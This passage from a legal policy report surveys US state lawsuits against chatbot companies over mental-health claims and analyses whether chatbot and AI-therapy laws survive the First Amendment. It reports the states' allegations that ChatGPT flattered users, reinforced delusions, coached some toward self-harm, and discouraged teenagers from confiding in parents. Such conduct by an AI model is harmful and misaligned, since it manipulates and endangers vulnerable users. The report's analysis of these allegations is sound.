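States without chatbot laws in force have been much more active. Some of their cases concern chatbots that posed as clinicians or that companies promoted as a source of clinical help.

| Date | State | Target | Main allegation or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Texas (investigation) | Meta AI Studio and Character.AI | Whether they misled consumers by marketing chatbots as mental health tools |
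| January 2026 | Kentucky | Character.AI | Deceptive and addictive design that hooks minors |
| May 2026 | Pennsylvania | Character.AI | A chatbot presented itself as a psychiatrist |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Promoting ChatGPT so that consumers believe it has clinical expertise |
| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | OpenAI | ChatGPT harmed young users, and the company misled the public about its safety |

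None of these twelve states had a companion or mental health chatbot law in force when it acted. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed laws that take effect in 2027, so those states could not have used them in October. Companies may be complying where the new laws apply, or states with new laws may still be preparing cases, so the pattern does not show that the laws are useless.

Florida accuses OpenAI of unfair and deceptive trade practices. The state has to show that OpenAI's promotion was misleading. It does not have to show that ChatGPT is a companion or a therapist, because consumer protection law covers almost anything a company sells. Florida's evidence could also matter in Utah, where HB 452 may cover a chatbot if a reasonable person would believe it can treat a mental health condition.

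Each of the eight states filed in its own courts under its own consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI won users' trust by designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities. Arkansas and Montana also accuse OpenAI of collecting young people's data unlawfully, Stanciuc reported.

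The states' second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and states have made this claim against opioid makers. The states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless it can meet safety conditions, which goes far beyond regulating chatbots for people in distress.

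OpenAI answered that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack. According to Levy, the company said its version for teenagers reduces exposure to self-harm content and users under 18 need a parent's permission. It also said nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average.

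Those figures do not disprove the allegations. A pupil who uses ChatGPT for algebra may also confide in it, and the average could be 15 minutes even if a small group talk to it for hours. But the states' complaints are not evidence of harm, and no court has yet tested them.

Even so, the suits weaken one argument for new statutes, because a state can already sue for deception or unlicensed practice if a company lets a chatbot claim to be a licensed psychiatrist. People who are harmed can also sue under older law. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive practices as possible claims. A law like Tennessee's mainly makes such a case easier to prove.

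Older law is much less useful before anyone has been hurt. It does not require a company to write a crisis protocol, publish it, count its referrals or submit to an audit. A company that makes no claims about safety may be hard to sue for deception, however its chatbot behaves. A judgment or settlement also binds only the companies in the case. When Meta settled with nearly every state in August 2026, the safety measures it accepted did not apply to its competitors. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", which is an argument for legislation.

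Older consumer law also does little to help a state keep honestly labelled therapy apps off the market, because those apps don't deceive anyone. Pennsylvania's licensing suit might give states another way to do so, but the court may never rule on it. Character.AI is in bankruptcy and trying to sell itself, which gives it good reason to settle before a judge decides, although bankruptcy does not generally stop a state from enforcing its regulations.

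## Does the First Amendment allow these laws?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to control what people say, and an honestly labelled therapy app offers its users only conversation. But states have long licensed people who treat others by talking. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have filed a First Amendment suit against a state chatbot law or AI therapy ban, so any forecast has to rely on cases about human therapists and social media.

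The outcome of such cases often depends on which test the court applies. A law that does not restrict speech usually need only be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. If a law restricts speech because of its subject or message, a court normally applies strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny falls between these two tests, and courts mostly apply it to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a limit on noise at night.

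### Talk therapy in *Chiles v. Salazar*

The most important precedent is *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking. A 2019 Colorado law forbids licensed counsellors to practise conversion therapy on minors, including any attempt to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. It lets counsellors offer acceptance and support, or help a client through a gender transition. Some of Chiles's clients wanted to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with their bodies. She risked a fine or the loss of her licence if she helped a minor do either.

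The lower courts treated therapy as professional conduct carried out through words, and asked only whether the law was rational. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, rejected that approach. He wrote that "the First Amendment is no word game" and that a state can't turn talk into conduct by calling it treatment. A ban on outdoor fires may stop a protester from burning a flag because it applies regardless of the protester's message, but Colorado's law applied to Chiles because of what she said. It also let her express one side of a dispute to her clients but not the other, which is viewpoint discrimination, the kind of speech restriction that courts tolerate least.

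The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without striking the law down. Den Haese explains in *The First Amendment in Therapy* that Colorado must now show those courts that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. SCOTUSblog reported that the justices had strongly hinted that the law would fail.

Several passages in Gorsuch's opinion matter for chatbots. He listed restrictions that do not normally trigger strict scrutiny, including laws against fraud and rules that make businesses disclose plain facts in commercial speech. He wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with professionals' qualifications, not their opinions. He also distinguished malpractice suits, in which a client must prove that a professional's breach of duty caused an injury. Bereaved families who sue need similar proof, so *Chiles* seems to threaten their lawsuits less than it threatens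 rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately about laws that restrict speech on a subject without taking a side. She argued that strict scrutiny exists mainly to stop officials from suppressing ideas, and that a neutral rule about what happens in a counsellor's office may pose little risk of that. She left the question for another case. Law professor Erwin Chemerinsky objects that her approach would significantly change the law. In *Conversion therapy and professional speech*, he points to a 2015 decision in which the justices applied strict scrutiny to a town's rules on outdoor signs simply because the rules varied with a sign's subject.

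Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. She argued that Colorado was regulating a medical treatment and restricted speech only incidentally, because the treatment consists of words. In her view, a standard of care necessarily favours some viewpoints over others. For example, a state may forbid doctors to encourage a patient's suicide while allowing them to discourage it. She warned that the ruling might make therapies that use only speech "effectively unregulatable". Gorsuch replied that medical opinion changes. Psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, and under Jackson's reasoning a state could then have stopped counsellors from affirming gay clients.

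Gorsuch's example is a good reason not to let a state enforce the professional consensus of the day whenever it likes. But it does not resolve Jackson's point about suicide, on which hardly anyone wants the state to be neutral. Chemerinsky suggests that a ban on therapists advising suicide might pass strict scrutiny, though he notes that the majority does not guarantee this.

### Whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech

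Unlike Chiles, who is a person with opinions, a chatbot has no constitutional rights. A company challenging one of these laws would therefore have to show that the chatbot's output is the company's own speech, or that users have a right to receive it.

Character.AI made both arguments when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit by Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and declined to rule on whether the output was speech, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported. She accepted, however, that the company could raise its users' First Amendment rights. The January 2026 settlement ended the case before she had to decide whether the output was speech.

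Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that without First Amendment protection, governments could restrict what people learn from chatbots based on viewpoint. A state could, for instance, forbid chatbots from criticising its governor. Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, rejected her argument, saying that a chatbot's output is not meant to communicate a person's thoughts.

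Branum's concern is a strong reason to protect users, even if Bergman is right that nobody at the company is speaking. The company's own claim is more mixed because its staff decide in general how the chatbot should discuss suicide, much as an editor sets a newspaper's policy, but no employee chooses its individual sentences. In a 2024 social media case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a company is expressing itself if it leaves decisions about content to AI.

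No later court appears to have settled the question. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If courts decide that neither companies nor users have a First Amendment interest in a chatbot's output, nearly all the state laws should survive a free speech challenge.

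### Therapy bans

A company challenging the Illinois act could use Gorsuch's main point to argue that its chatbot only produces words, and that the act applies because of what those words are for. The act bars a chatbot from treating a user's depression but not from helping the same user with a tax return. The company could add that Illinois lets clergy and peer supporters hold similar conversations without a therapist's licence. In *Chiles*, Colorado conceded that unlicensed "life coaches" could lawfully give the advice it had barred Chiles from giving.

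Illinois would reply that its act doesn't discriminate by viewpoint. It forbids unlicensed treatment of grief whatever the chatbot advises, and it regulates who may conduct therapy, which is close to Gorsuch's description of a traditional licensing law. The state could use Kagan's concurrence to argue for a more lenient test, which she and Sotomayor seem open to. Jackson would probably go at least as far, but Illinois would need two more votes for a majority.

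The licensing argument has two weaknesses. First, Gorsuch noted that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dates only from 1976, so the tradition of licensing talk-based treatment is short. Second, a licensing law normally provides a way to qualify, but a chatbot cannot take an examination, and the Illinois act bars even licensed therapists from letting one communicate therapeutically with clients. Rhode Island's ban is easier to defend on this second point because it allows such communication if the client consents and a therapist remains responsible.

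If a court applied strict scrutiny, Illinois would struggle to justify its ban on the evidence. The state has a compelling interest in protecting patients, but trials suggest that some purpose-built chatbots modestly help adults with depression, and Utah regulates such products without banning them. A judge could ask why Illinois did not try regulation first. The ban on honestly labelled products for adults would probably fail strict scrutiny and probably survive any weaker test, which makes it the most vulnerable of the main kinds of law to a First Amendment challenge.

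A court could reasonably treat some of the clauses that bind clinicians as regulating conduct. For example, a rule that a psychologist must review a treatment plan drafted by AI concerns how she works. But the ban on using AI to offer clients empathy or reassurance is closer to the law in *Chiles*.

### False claims to be a therapist

A ban on claiming that a chatbot is a therapist is the kind of law safest from a First Amendment challenge. Fraud is on Gorsuch's list of exceptions, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. The state only has to prove that the claim was false or misleading, not that chatbots are dangerous or that human therapists are better. A company can comply without changing what else its chatbot discusses.

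The strongest argument against a particular law would be that it reaches beyond fraud. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to let the government punish false statements merely because they were false. If a user writes a play and asks a chatbot to voice the psychiatrist, for example, nobody is deceived. Tennessee's law also bars companies from representing that an AI system can act as a qualified mental health professional, and a company with good trial results might one day make a similar claim truthfully. A court could protect either kind of speech and leave the rest of the law in place.

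### Notices that a chatbot is not human

The state's argument for a disclosure rule is almost as strong. "You are talking to an AI" is a short statement of fact that no company disputes, and Gorsuch confirmed that courts are generally less strict in reviewing requirements to disclose such facts in commercial speech. *SCOTUS to Colorado*, by the trade association NetChoice, presents *Chiles* as a warning to states that impose disclosures on AI systems, but it gives too little weight to this exception.

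The exception has limits. A company could argue that a private conversation about a bereavement is not commercial speech, even if the user pays for it. It could also cite *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the 2018 case in which the justices ruled against a California law requiring unlicensed pregnancy centres to post a notice saying they were unlicensed. The notice was true, but California had not shown a real need for it and had made it burdensome to display.

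Under that precedent, a single notice at the start of a conversation is easier to defend than Washington's hourly reminders for minors, because no experiment supports the one-hour interval. But showing a line of text costs a chatbot company very little, and some users do mistake chatbots for people.

Warnings about health effects are more vulnerable. A federal judge blocked Colorado's warning requirement for young social media users in 2025, and the state's appeal is before the Tenth Circuit. NetChoice (2026) cited that ruling and *Chiles* in its challenge to Minnesota's warnings about social media and mental health. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) reported that challengers went to court over California's warnings in October 2026. NetChoice sued over New York's on 13 November. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) wrote for the association that the state was making websites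 discourage people from using them. California's SB 243 requires a mild warning of this kind, in which companies must tell users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

### Crisis protocols

The crisis rule in New York's first companion law requires a private company to deliver a message because of what the user has just written. *NIFLA* supports a challenge here too, because the same California law required licensed pregnancy centres to advertise state services that included abortion.

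New York has a good reply. Chatbot companies do not oppose crisis lines the way the pregnancy centres opposed abortion, and most leading chatbots already refer suicidal users to them. A phone number is factual, and the duty arises only when a user seems to be in danger. Preventing suicide is a compelling interest. The weak point is the lack of data on whether referrals from chatbots work. A court applying strict scrutiny might want evidence rather than common sense alone, though it would struggle to identify a less restrictive way to tell users where to get help.

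States take a greater risk when they suppress conversation. California requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide, and an operator that applied it crudely might stop a widow from discussing her husband's death. The free speech group FIRE criticises a New York bill, S 5668, on First Amendment grounds. The bill would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours after a user expressed possible self-harm. That would block far more speech than a referral does, when the user may want to talk.

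### Limits on features for minors

States have more power to protect children than adults, but they have no general power to decide which ideas children can encounter. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had admitted it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm.

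A more recent ruling helps the states. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law that requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account on many social media sites. Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny and thought the law passed. He distinguished *Brown* because Ohio was addressing the effects of using social media, not the ideas children might find there, and because it had better evidence, including findings by the US Surgeon General. However, he acknowledged that much of the research shows only correlation.

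No other judge joined that reasoning. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio because NetChoice had challenged the whole law without first showing how it applied to the range of websites it covers. Judge Ritz dissented and thought the law failed strict scrutiny. The ruling therefore does not establish that limits on children's technology can pass that test. *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026) called the ruling an unusual setback for NetChoice, which has persuaded courts to block most of the similar laws it has challenged.

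Clay's distinction between effects and ideas fits some chatbot rules better than others. California's time limits and its ban on push notifications apply whatever the chatbot discusses, so a court might apply only intermediate scrutiny. Unlike New York's law, California's lets parents change those settings, and Clay thought parental involvement would itself reduce the harm.

New York's ban on flattery is harder to defend. A challenger could call it viewpoint discrimination, because a chatbot can legally tell a pupil that her essay is dull but might break the law by telling her it is brilliant. The state could answer that it objects to a manipulative technique, not to sincere praise, and experiments show that sycophantic chatbots can change whom people turn to for advice. But the participants in those experiments were adults, and the act does not define flattery by whether it is sincere. Clay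 gave "controversial" and "aesthetically pleasing" as examples of standards that can leave officials too much discretion, and "flattery" has some of the same vagueness.

The ban on promoting suicide to minors also favours a viewpoint, since chatbots may still discourage suicide. Even so, it is probably the item on New York's list that would best withstand a First Amendment challenge. The state has a very strong interest in preventing suicide among minors, and the rule lets them discuss suicidal feelings with the chatbot.

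### Age checks after *Paxton*

Limits for minors depend on age checks, which can deter adults who want to stay anonymous. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual content harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults who must prove their age is incidental.

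That reasoning applies well to the New York act's ban on sexually explicit material for minors but poorly to its other bans, because children have a First Amendment right to read opinions, compliments and most other things a chatbot writes. A company could argue that *Paxton* covers age checks only for material the state may keep from minors. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* argues that a government may restrict the digital counterpart of any product or service it may restrict in the physical world, which would extend the principle well beyond obscenity.

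The narrower reading seems safer because the majority in *Paxton* relied on the kind of material at issue. Even Clay, who sided with Ohio, applied strict scrutiny to a law that covered ordinary social media. The anonymity and deletion rules in New York's act would help the state under either test, but it would still have to justify the features ban itself.

A lawsuit over Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act may produce a ruling on this soon. NetChoice sued in November 2026 to block the act, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires "proportionate" age assurance. The association argues that Vermont has not defined that standard and that websites would have to collect sensitive information from everyone (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). It has also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act, another law meant to protect children online (Dickerson, 2026,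 *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). Neither suit is about either state's chatbot or therapy laws.

### Why nobody seems to have sued yet

Many of the chatbot laws have not taken effect, and large companies support some of them. OpenAI, for example, backed Adam's Law. A company that already gives out crisis numbers has little to gain from challenging a law that requires it. The makers of therapy apps have more to gain from a challenge, but they are smaller, and Ash's maker withdrew the app from Illinois instead of suing.

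A company could challenge one of these laws without first breaking it and being fined. Chiles sued before Colorado took any action against her, and the Supreme Court let her proceed because she faced a credible threat of enforcement. She also challenged the law only as it applied to her own work, whereas NetChoice, a trade association, lost in Ohio after challenging an entire statute. Illinois would therefore be more likely to lose to the maker of a single honestly labelled app, suing over the app's conversations with adults, than to a trade association.

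An adult who lost access to the app could also sue. Two of the three judges in the Ohio case held that NetChoice could not assert the rights of the children who use its members' websites, but a user could assert her own right to receive information. The court might then not have to decide whether the chatbot's maker was speaking.
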